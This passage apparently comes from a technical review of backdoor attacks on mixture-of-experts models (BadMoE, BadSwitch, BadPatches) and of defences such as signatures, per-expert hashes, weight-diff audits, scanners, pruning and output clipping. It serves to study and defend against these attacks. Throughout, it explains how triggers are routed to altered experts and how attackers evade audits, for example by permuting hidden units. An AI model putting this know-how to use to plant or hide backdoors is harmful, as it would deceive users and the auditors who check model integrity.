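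The forced-routing test shows that the altered experts produce the behaviour only when they receive the particular input vectors that the trigger creates. This was predictable for Mixtral, because each altered expert already ran on about a fifth of ordinary tokens without producing the behaviour.

These tests leave the retrained attention modules in place, so they don't show whether the backdoor also depends on those modules. Putting the two altered experts into an otherwise original model and adding the trigger would show whether it does. The current results support the claim that the backdoor depends on two experts, but not the stronger claim that it lies entirely inside them.

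### How much the altered experts contribute

An expert can be necessary for a behaviour without dominating the layer. Wang and colleagues measured this with the routed share, comparing 500 prompts with and without the trigger in the altered models. Together, the two altered experts had these average shares over all the tokens in a prompt:

| Model | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 24.42% | 27.06% |
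| OLMoE | 0.53% | 4.17% |
| DeepSeek | 0.81% | 3.25% |

In OLMoE and DeepSeek, other experts supplied more than 95 percent of the total length of the routed contributions, averaged over the prompt. But a trigger is only a small part of a prompt, so this average combines a few affected tokens with many that the trigger hardly affects. The study also measured each expert separately, and dividing an expert's average share by its load gives its average share when selected. The last column below shows this result, which I calculated and the study doesn't report. In each model, expert A is the altered expert whose share rose more.

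| Altered expert | Load, without → with trigger | Output length when selected | Average share | Share when selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral A | 19.58% → 22.82% | 2.0 times as long | 11.99% → 15.36% | 61% → 67% |
| Mixtral B | 22.35% → 21.03% | About the same | 12.43% → 11.70% | 56% → 56% |
| OLMoE A | 1.87% → 7.80% | 4.9 times as long | 0.43% → 4.02% | 23% → 52% |
| OLMoE B | 0.30% → 1.14% | 0.8 times as long | 0.09% → 0.15% | 30% → 13% |
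| DeepSeek A | 2.98% → 7.56% | 15.5 times as long | 0.31% → 2.67% | 10% → 35% |
| DeepSeek B | 2.83% → 3.15% | 1.1 times as long | 0.50% → 0.58% | 18% → 18% |

When OLMoE's expert A ran on a triggered prompt, it supplied on average about 52 percent of the total length of the eight selected experts' contributions, compared with 12.5 percent under an even split. DeepSeek's expert A supplied about 35 percent, compared with 17 percent under an even split among six. Mixtral's 67 percent is less remarkable because an even split between its two running experts would give 50 percent.

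Even these figures average over the trigger's own tokens and any others on which the expert ran. A rough estimate for the extra tokens alone assumes that the expert's load and share on the original tokens stayed the same, so the extra share came entirely from the extra tokens. For OLMoE, (4.02 − 0.43) / (7.80 − 1.87) gives a share of about 61 percent on those tokens, and the figure for DeepSeek is 52 percent. For Mixtral the result is 104 percent, which is impossible, so in that model at least, the expert's share must also have risen on tokens where it would have run anyway. Attention could cause this by carrying the trigger's influence to later tokens.

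The attack evidently succeeds without taking over the layer: it has only moderate influence on most of the tokens it reaches, and later layers turn a change of direction into a different answer. On a token where one expert has a share of 52 percent, the length bound still allows its contribution to point up to 67 degrees away from the routed sum. Shares may well be much higher on some tokens.

Almost all of the growth was in one of the two experts. In OLMoE, the other expert's share when selected fell. Wang and colleagues restored or silenced the two together, so the causal tests don't show whether the other expert was needed.

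It would have been hard to tell what happened from the gate weights alone. In OLMoE, the router's average pre-selection probability for the pair rose only from 1.92 to 2.21 percent, while the pair's combined load quadrupled and expert A's output vector became five times as long. This is a practical example of why the routing-mass bound is of little use when expert outputs can grow.

Like all routed shares, these leave out the residual stream and, in the DeepSeek model, the shared experts. Both columns of measurements come from altered models. Running the same triggered prompts through an unaltered model would show how much of the increase comes from the trigger alone. The trigger probably causes much of the rise in load, because Wang and colleagues picked triggers that the original router already sent to these experts. It is harder to guess whether the longer outputs come from the retrained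 weights or from the unusual input.

### BadSwitch and the need for cooperative routing

An attack called BadSwitch takes nearly the opposite approach to routing. In *Who Speaks for the Trigger?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) picked the experts in each layer whose training gradients differed most between triggered and clean examples. They then retrained the model while allowing triggered inputs to use only those experts. They picked three of the eight experts in each Switch Transformer layer and 18 of the 64 routed experts in each layer of the DeepSeek model, so the groups were not especially small.

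With this restriction, the attack succeeded on 90 to 100 percent of triggered inputs in two classification tasks on three models. For longer answers, the success rate ranged from 53 to 100 percent. When Zhao and colleagues instead used two random groups of experts in Switch Transformer, the success rate on film sentences fell from 90 percent to 53 percent with one group and 42 percent with the other.

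Besides altered weights, such a backdoor needs the program that runs the model to recognize the trigger and then limit the router's choices. Anyone who controls that program could make it return the attacker's answer without altering any expert. The attack makes more sense for a company manipulating its own service, one of the study's scenarios, than for someone who uploads a checkpoint and hopes others will run it.

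Wang and colleagues therefore repeated BadSwitch on their three models without altering the router at test time. The attack succeeded on between 0 and 15.7 percent of triggered inputs, and some of those successes were ordinary errors. The altered Mixtral model labelled 6.4 percent of triggered negative film sentences as positive, but it also got 4.5 percent of clean sentences wrong. Hardly any backdoor remained, even though BadSwitch had used far more triggered training examples than BadMoE.

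Those results seem to conflict with one from the original study. When Zhao and colleagues let triggered inputs use all eight experts in Switch Transformer, which is ordinary routing, the attack still succeeded 87 percent of the time. The most likely explanation is that the model in that test learned the backdoor under ordinary routing, while the model in the repeat learned it under restricted routing and was then tested without the restriction. The models also differ, so this remains a guess. If it is right, the low figures show that a model trained with restricted routing comes to rely on it, not that ordinary routing prevents backdoors.

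The original study's figures also look noisy. It reports success rates of 90.4, 78.4 and 69.9 percent in different places for what appear to be the same settings on film sentences. Clean accuracy varied between 50 and 89 percent as the number of allowed experts changed, with no clear trend. Both random groups did worse than all three figures for the chosen experts, so choosing the experts probably helps, but it is uncertain by how much.

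Its claim to preserve accuracy better than ordinary backdoors is weaker still. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on film sentences, an ordinary backdoor left the DeepSeek model with 48 percent accuracy. Wang and colleagues planted the same kind of backdoor in the same model with far fewer triggered examples and measured 97 percent accuracy and 99 percent attack success, so the ordinary method doesn't necessarily damage the model.

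### A vision attack that depends on where the trigger goes

Routing can also determine whether a model learns a backdoor from poisoned training data, even when no one chooses which experts to alter. Mixture-of-experts vision models divide an image into small patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Some of these models process only the patches that the router scores highly. In *BadPatches*, te Lintelo, Chan and Picek (2025) added a trigger and a false label to a few training images and then trained four such models in the usual way.

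They compared a trigger at a fixed spot with one spread over patches likely to show the main object. Routers tend to keep these patches. Both versions changed the same number of pixels. The table gives attack success rates when one training image in 2,000 contained the trigger.

| Model | Patches kept | Trigger at a fixed spot | Trigger on likely patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-MoE | 50% | 1.6 | 84.5 |
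| E³ | 30% | 82.5 | 92.1 |
| ViMoE | 100% | 15.6 | 87.1 |
| pMoE | 25% for each expert | 58.5 | 96.6 |

Te Lintelo and colleagues attribute the large difference in V-MoE to the router, which often discards a fixed trigger or splits it between patches. Discarding can't fully explain the difference, because ViMoE keeps every patch and shows almost as large a gap. E³ discards 70 percent of its patches, yet it learned the fixed trigger far better than V-MoE or ViMoE did. These comparisons are loose, since each model had its own training images and task, but they suggest that other differences matter too. For example, the trigger placed on likely patches consisted of many small copies, while the fixed trigger was a single square.

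The claim about splitting has better evidence. In V-MoE, with one in 1,000 training images poisoned, larger patches raised the fixed trigger's success rate from 63.6 to 81.5 percent. Poisoning 5 percent of the images also closed most of the gap, with the fixed trigger succeeding at least 97.5 percent of the time in all four models. Placement therefore mainly reduces the number of poisoned images an attacker needs.

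This attack puts the trigger in the most important parts of the picture, whereas BadMoE looks for experts that the task seldom needs. Te Lintelo and colleagues argue that the same experts therefore process both the trigger and ordinary features, and they found that removing rarely active neurons from V-MoE's experts hardly weakened the backdoor. This result counts against the idea that backdoors naturally form in rarely used experts. However, training could change every expert, so the result is no evidence that altering only a few would be enough in a vision model.

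### Behaviours concentrated in unaltered experts

If ordinary training already ties some behaviours to particular experts, it is less surprising that an attacker can do so on purpose. In *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) looked for such experts by comparing pairs of inputs that showed opposite behaviours, such as a safe and an unsafe answer. They identified the experts that ran more often for one behaviour than for the other, then switched those experts on or off while the model was running, without changing any weights.

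Across six language models and 11 benchmarks, this control raised safety by up to 20 percent and faithfulness by up to 27 percent. Because these are the largest gains, they show that behaviours can be concentrated in some experts, but they don't establish that most behaviours are. The same kind of control can also make a model less safe.

Forcing experts to run had an effect in Fayyaz and colleagues' experiments, but it had none on clean prompts in the BadMoE models. The two findings are compatible. The experts that Fayyaz and colleagues identified had learned to make a general kind of answer more likely across many inputs, so running them more often shifts the model towards that kind of answer. BadMoE's training rewarded the planted answer only when the trigger was present, and taught the altered experts to behave normally on all other inputs.

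## Checks and designs that protect expert weights

It is much easier to verify that a model's weights are the ones the developer released than to judge whether those weights were sound in the first place. No current check can reliably judge soundness.

### Checksums and signatures

A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated number, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash. But an attacker who can replace a model on a website can usually replace the hash published beside it. Digital signatures address this by having the developer sign the hash with a private key, so that anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature.

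A large model consists of many files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists the hash of every file and puts one signature on the whole list. The list can include configuration files as well as weights, which is useful because a changed renormalization setting can severely damage a model whose weights are intact.

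An attacker can sign an altered model with their own key, so a valid signature protects users only if they know who should have signed the model. The software announced in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore checks a signature against a claimed identity that the user supplies. Developers can also use their organization's existing certificates. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), two large model hubs, Nvidia's NGC and Google's Kaggle, have integrated the signing format.

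Signing protects against only some supply-chain attacks. *Position*, a paper on the risks of open models, lists both replaced models and models trained on poisoned data. A signature exposes a replaced model, but a developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data will still sign the result. Maruseac and colleagues plan to add signed details such as training data sources, working with the Coalition for Secure AI, the industry group that published *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). Those records would help an investigation, but their accuracy would depend on the developer who wrote them.

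### A hash for each expert

OMS hashes whole files, and one file usually holds many experts, so a failed check doesn't show which expert changed. A developer could instead hash each expert's three matrices together with its layer, its position in the layer and its number format. Including the position would reveal whether a conversion program had swapped two experts. The routers, attention modules and settings would need hashes too.

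For DeepSeek-R1, which has 14,906 experts (257 in each of 58 layers), the list of hashes would take up about half a megabyte at 32 bytes per hash. (The total of 15,677 that Su and colleagues give also counts three layers without experts.) The developer could also build a Merkle tree by combining the hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains to sign. To verify one expert, a server then needs only that expert's weights, the signed hash and about 14 other hashes, which suits a model whose experts are on many GPUs.

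Hashing each expert separately is most useful after loading, when an operator could rehash a few experts at a time in GPU memory and find a flipped bit that checking the stored file would miss. The fault would still affect users until that expert was checked.

Converting the weights to another number format changes nearly every byte, so the developer's hashes no longer match. If the conversion software is deterministic, the operator can run it on two separate machines and sign the converted copy if the results match. An intruder who controls the serving machine could falsify the check, so a separate machine should do the comparison.

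### Comparison with a trusted checkpoint

A fine-tuned model is supposed to differ from its original, so a hash mismatch doesn't prove tampering. Subtracting the original weights from the new ones at least shows where the changes are. If someone altered only two experts, the difference is zero for all the others.

Wang and colleagues tested this on BadMoE. The two altered experts ranked highest both by how much their weights had changed and by the change in their output length. But the size of the weight change did not distinguish the attack from a matching fine-tune on clean data. The median ratio between the two weight changes was 1.001, and BadMoE's was larger in three of six settings, the number expected by chance.

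They then compared the original Mixtral with a backdoored version and a cleanly fine-tuned version, using 100 clean news prompts to set thresholds and 200 others for the test. In the table, AUROC is the probability that a prompt scores higher in the backdoored model than in the clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Change measured | AUROC | Flagged in backdoored model | Flagged in clean model |
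|---|---|---|---|
| Router's probabilities | 0.427 | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Which experts run | 0.494 | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Length of expert outputs | 0.883 | 55.0% | 1.0% |
| All three combined | 0.729 | 13.0% | 8.5% |

BadMoE doesn't change the router, so the router measures failed as expected, and combining them with the useful measure only weakened it. An auditor could separate these two models more reliably by averaging output lengths over many prompts, but that wouldn't establish malice. The auditor would need many harmless fine-tunes to learn how much they normally differ from one another. Detecting triggered prompts within the backdoored model barely worked, with an AUROC of 0.576.

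An attacker can also make the subtraction misleading. If they reorder an expert's intermediate entries the same way in all three matrices, the expert's output stays the same but nearly every weight looks different. The auditor has to match up the entries before subtracting, or compare outputs instead of weights.

Another approach is to interpret the weight changes. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, extracted the strongest directions from the weight difference and translated each into a ranked list of words. Their best method ranked a word naming the backdoor in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Reordering the hidden units hid the backdoor from the weight-based methods, and training the model to behave like its original on clean inputs hid it from methods that compare activations or output probabilities. No single method withstood both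 evasions.

They also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. One method that ranked a backdoor's trigger first or second ranked it just as high in the control. The method can therefore pick out a trigger the model has learned to recognize even when the model has no backdoor. All these tests used Qwen3.5-4B, a small dense model.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use similar directions to monitor a running model. Their program records the normal range of each direction's cosine similarity with the model's activations and flags inputs that fall outside it. Across nine setups, it flagged 93 to 100 percent of triggered uses and under 1 percent of benign inputs. The tested models were dense, and a mixture-of-experts model could need far more monitoring. A new input is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n inputs seen so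 far, so it sets a new high or low on one direction with probability 2/n. The false alarm rate across t directions is therefore at most about 2t/n.

Zhong and Raghunathan take 20 directions from each matrix, so two altered experts give 40 directions from their down matrices, and the bound falls to 1 percent after 8,000 inputs. If a fine-tune had changed all 1,024 experts in OLMoE, there would be 20,480 directions, and the bound would take about 4.1 million inputs to fall to 1 percent, though the actual rate could fall much sooner.

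When the exact original isn't available, another public model can stand in for it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train such a model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. It learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one, so they then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. For a backdoor triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter, the difference on triggered prompts was 204 standard deviations above the benign average, compared with 3.7 on prompts that nearly matched the trigger. The training takes about as much compute as a short round of instruction tuning.

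The method relies on the test prompts including something close to the trigger, and Haselhorst and colleagues added a few such groups by hand. That is reasonable for a backdoor about a topic, but BadMoE's triggers are two tokens chosen for where the router sends them, and they may not relate to any topic. The suspect models were again dense. An imitation of a mixture-of-experts model would also have to reproduce the jumps where the router changes experts, which could raise the disagreement on ordinary prompts.

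### Audits of weight and output lengths

Without a reference, an auditor can still look for weights of abnormal size. One pass over the weights gives the largest entry and the norm of every matrix. This would expose a flipped top exponent bit, and a down-projection matrix enlarged tenfold would probably stand out from its neighbours.

Smaller faults barely change a matrix's Frobenius norm. Each matrix of a Kimi K3 expert has about 11 million entries. If they are typically about 0.01 in size, the norm is about 33, and a bit flip that turns one entry into 0.16 increases it by about 0.001 percent. Checking the largest entry would reveal the fault only if 0.16 were unusually large for that matrix.

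Matrix lengths also mislead when someone moves scale from one matrix to another. An auditor can avoid this by taking row j of the up matrix and column j of the down matrix, which belong to the same intermediate entry, and multiplying their lengths:

size_j = ‖u_j‖ ‖d_j‖

Dividing the row by ten and multiplying the column by ten doesn't change this number, and reordering the entries changes only the order of the list. The gate matrix needs a separate check because SiLU isn't linear.

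Recording the experts' outputs on sample text is more direct, but it flags harmless super experts. An operator who deleted Qwen3-30B-A3B's three most extreme early experts because they looked suspicious would wreck the model. Developers could prevent this by publishing each expert's expected peak output. Two research groups measured nearly the same peak for the strongest expert in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so these values seem stable enough to publish.

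Output audits can miss a backdoor just as easily. On ordinary prompts, one of the altered experts in OLMoE had an average output size of 0.122 per entry, smaller than the other altered expert's 0.178. The trigger raised it to 0.599, but an auditor without the trigger would never see that increase. An audit of output size also misses any alteration that changes the direction of an expert's output without making it larger.

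### Running every expert is cheap, but finding a trigger is not

An output audit covers only the experts that run. If an expert has load L and tokens are independent, the chance that M tokens all miss it is

(1 − L)^M

A load of 0.3 percent is realistic, since one of the experts BadMoE altered in OLMoE had a load that low. A test of 1,000 tokens would miss such an expert about 5 percent of the time, and a test of 2,300 tokens about 0.1 percent. If each of DeepSeek-R1's 14,906 experts had at least this load, a test of about 4,730 tokens would miss an average of at most 0.01 experts.

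Real tokens aren't independent. An expert that the router uses only for Thai may not run once in a million tokens of English, so the sample should cover many languages and subjects. The auditor should list the experts that never ran, and can then run them directly, bypassing the router. Running all 384 experts instead of 6 in each layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro multiplies the expert computation by 64, which is practical for a few thousand tokens. But training doesn't constrain an expert's output on inputs it never receives, so these forced runs mainly help find broken numbers or differences from a trusted copy.

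Running an altered expert is not enough to trigger its backdoor. Forcing BadMoE's altered experts to run on clean prompts never produced the planted behaviour. Testing every two-token sequence as a possible trigger would take 29 days at 1,000 tests per second, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000², or 2.5 billion, such sequences. Testing every three-token sequence would take about 4,000 years. Even the right sequence might fail if it were in the wrong place or in the wrong kind of prompt.

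If several sequences work, a random search needs proportionally fewer tries. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that partial or corrupted triggers often activate a backdoor, and that in some models a single token of the trigger is enough. In those models, the search would drop to 50,000 tests. An attacker could respond by training the model to ignore partial or corrupted triggers.

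Watching for unusual load doesn't help much either. Even when Wang and colleagues put the trigger in each of 800 film sentences, the altered experts ran less often than the median expert in their layer.

### Scanners for unknown backdoors

The most practical recent scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), uses memorization to narrow the search for triggers. It gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data, looks for strings that recur, and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. It detected 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed planted answer when triggered and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with a sample this small the true rate could be as high as about 20 percent. The models had 270 million to 14 billion weights, and all came from dense families.

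Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a broader defence. The scanner depends on the model having memorized its poisoned examples, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorization when they tried it on a backdoor of their own.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) reports internal features common to many different backdoors in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models. Suppressing these features reduced attack success, and amplifying them produced the planted behaviours on clean prompts. If that holds widely, an auditor wouldn't need to guess each backdoor separately. However, the abstract mentions no mixture-of-experts model, and attackers can train against a feature they know about.

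Other results are less encouraging. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known planted action to a trigger defined by meaning, such as a particular year. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) reported on a multi-year US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors. They found that statistical analysis of weights is fast but loses much of its power on large models. Reconstructing the trigger worked better but needed far more computation. They also found that ordinary training can create accidental triggers, so even a working trigger doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model.

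### Defences tested against BadMoE

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a defence could disable BadMoE without first detecting it. They applied six general defences to a Mixtral model with the planted insult and to models with three ordinary backdoors in the same two experts. Each figure comes from one training run.

| Defence | BadMoE success | Ordinary backdoors, success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 96.5–99.0% |
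| Deleting out-of-place words from prompts | 96.0% | 36.5–67.0% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 98.5% | 76.0–90.0% |
| Pruning weights | 85.5% | 11.0–82.0% |
| Storing weights at lower precision | 99.0% | 97.5–99.0% |
| Changing how the model picks words | 98.0% | 94.5–98.0% |
| CROW, a retraining method | 81.5% | 0–36.0% |

Fine-tuning on 4,000 clean examples for three passes still left BadMoE at 92.5 percent. A seventh defence, a scanner that searches for the planted answer, scored the backdoored models 0.750 to 0.829, below its alarm threshold of 0.9. Lowering the threshold wouldn't have helped, because the clean OLMoE models scored higher than the backdoored ones.

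The trigger seems to explain why retraining fails better than Wang and colleagues' suggestion that little-used experts receive few updates. Few updates can't be the main reason, because the ordinary backdoors were in the same experts and CROW removed one of them completely. In a separate test, deleting out-of-place words reduced the success rate of an ordinary trigger in Mixtral by about 60 points, whether the attacker had retrained two experts or all of them. The same defence reduced the success rate of BadMoE's trigger by at most 3 points in Mixtral and by 17 to 19 points in OLMoE, where it stayed above 80 percent.

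Two further defences targeted the experts themselves. In every layer, expert pruning removed all experts whose load fell below a cutoff. Rerouting blocked only the least-used experts in each layer (two of eight in Mixtral and eight of 64 in OLMoE) and sent their tokens to the router's next choice. Neither defence needs a trusted copy or any knowledge of the attack.

| Model and defence | Insult success | Quality of clean answers | Summaries | Product classification |
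|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, none | 100.0% | 5.89 | 38.22 | 74.83% |
| Mixtral, pruning | 0% | 3.27 | 29.81 | 46.33% |
| Mixtral, rerouting | 18.0% | 5.30 | 35.98 | 56.33% |
| OLMoE, none | 100.0% | 5.43 | 31.56 | 52.00% |
| OLMoE, pruning | 0% | 2.93 | 5.90 | 24.00% |
| OLMoE, rerouting | 0.5% | 4.47 | 22.09 | 47.00% |

Pruning stopped the backdoor but severely damaged unrelated tasks. The damage is less surprising given that the cutoffs, 25 percent for Mixtral and 12.5 percent for OLMoE, equal the average expert loads. The defence therefore deleted every expert with below-average use, probably more than half of them. This result is weak evidence about the effect of deleting only the few least-used experts.

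Rerouting is a better trade-off, though it still lowered Mixtral's score on product classification by 18.5 points. An attacker who expected rerouting could choose busier experts, which also worked well in the tests described earlier. Replacing the altered experts with their original weights stopped the attack completely, but that requires a trusted copy and might also undo the intended effects of the fine-tuning.

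### Limiting what one expert can do

A model's design could restrict the damage even when every check fails. The simplest measure is to clip each expert's output, shortening it to a length C whenever it is longer. The original and altered outputs then can't differ by more than 2C, so if the altered experts have routing mass m, the direct change in the layer's output satisfies

‖Δh‖ ≤ 2 C m

Low routing mass now offers real protection. In the earlier example, an expert with a gate weight of 0.01 moved the layer's output by 10 because nothing limited its length. With C = 2, it could move it by at most 0.04. The calculation costs almost nothing next to running the expert. (The program must also replace infinite or invalid numbers, which it can't rescale.)

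One limit for all experts would cripple a super expert, so the operator would need to set a separate limit for each expert from a trusted checkpoint. Clipping might still do little against BadMoE. In Mixtral, the trigger only doubled the output size of one altered expert, so a limit of three times the ordinary size would seldom apply. In the DeepSeek model, however, the trigger increased the output size 15.5-fold, and the same limit would cut the output to about a fifth of that size. An attacker who knew the limit could train the backdoor to work within it.

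Normalizing every expert's output to the same length is stricter. With renormalized gate weights, an expert's routed share would then equal its gate weight, and enlarging its matrices would not increase it. But the expert could no longer produce a smaller output when it has little to add, and a model would have to be trained this way from the start. The closest evidence is the experiment on dense models in which normalizing each layer's output slightly improved perplexity. That experiment normalized the output of the whole layer, and Kimi K3 normalizes the routed sum, so neither shows how much normalizing each expert separately would hurt performance.

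Robust aggregation is a poor fit for mixture-of-experts layers. In distributed training, engineers sometimes replace the average of many machines' results with the median, so that one faulty machine can't move it far. This works because the machines estimate roughly the same quantity, but experts are supposed to compute different things. If three experts contribute (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), their sum is (1, 1, 1), but taking the median of each entry gives (0, 0, 0). The median also gives Mixtral no protection, because Mixtral combines two experts per token and the median of two values is their average.

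Comparing copies of the same expert makes more sense. Operators already duplicate busy experts on several GPUs, and occasionally running two copies on the same input would reveal a memory fault in either. It wouldn't reveal a change to the file both were loaded from.

For models assembled from outside contributions, the provider can vet each expert before using it. Testing each expert on its own takes little compute and would have exposed the poisoned mathematics expert of Kim and colleagues. Retraining the unsafe experts is more demanding because preference training needs several copies of the model in GPU memory. The defensive expert described earlier cut harmful answers to 0.58 percent against an older attack, but it was much less effective against the new one.

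Retraining can be limited to certain layers. When Kim and colleagues restricted their attack to layers 8 to 15 of the Llama model, it scored 75.38, nearly as high as the full attack. It scored 21.15 when restricted to the earlier layers and zero when restricted to the later ones. Their most effective safety training accordingly changed the experts in only four layers, 8 to 11. They also recommend filtering the model's inputs and outputs. This doesn't require knowing which expert is at fault, but attackers can sometimes evade the filters.

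The table sets the main checks and designs against three kinds of alteration.

| Check or design | File changed after signing | Backdoor present before signing | Memory fault after loading | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the files | Detects | Misses | Misses | The user must know the right signer |
| Hash of each loaded expert | Detects and locates | Misses | Detects at the next check | Conversion requires new hashes |
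| Comparison with a trusted checkpoint | Locates | Locates, if the reference is older and clean | Locates, if run on loaded weights | Can't tell malice from fine-tuning |
| Weight and output lengths | Detects gross scaling | Usually misses | Detects large exponent faults | Flags super experts |
| Running every expert | Detects broken experts | Misses without the trigger | Detects broken experts | Needs varied text |
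| Memorization scanner | Finds some fixed triggers | Finds some fixed triggers | Misses | Tested on dense models |
| Testing contributed experts alone | Detects openly harmful behaviour | Detects openly harmful behaviour | Misses | Retraining unsafe experts is expensive |
| Blocking little-used experts | May disable a backdoor | May disable a backdoor | Helps only if the faulty expert is blocked | Harms other tasks; busier experts escape |
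| Clipping expert outputs | Limits size, not direction | Limits size, not direction | Limits the damage from faulty experts | Needs limits set from a clean model |
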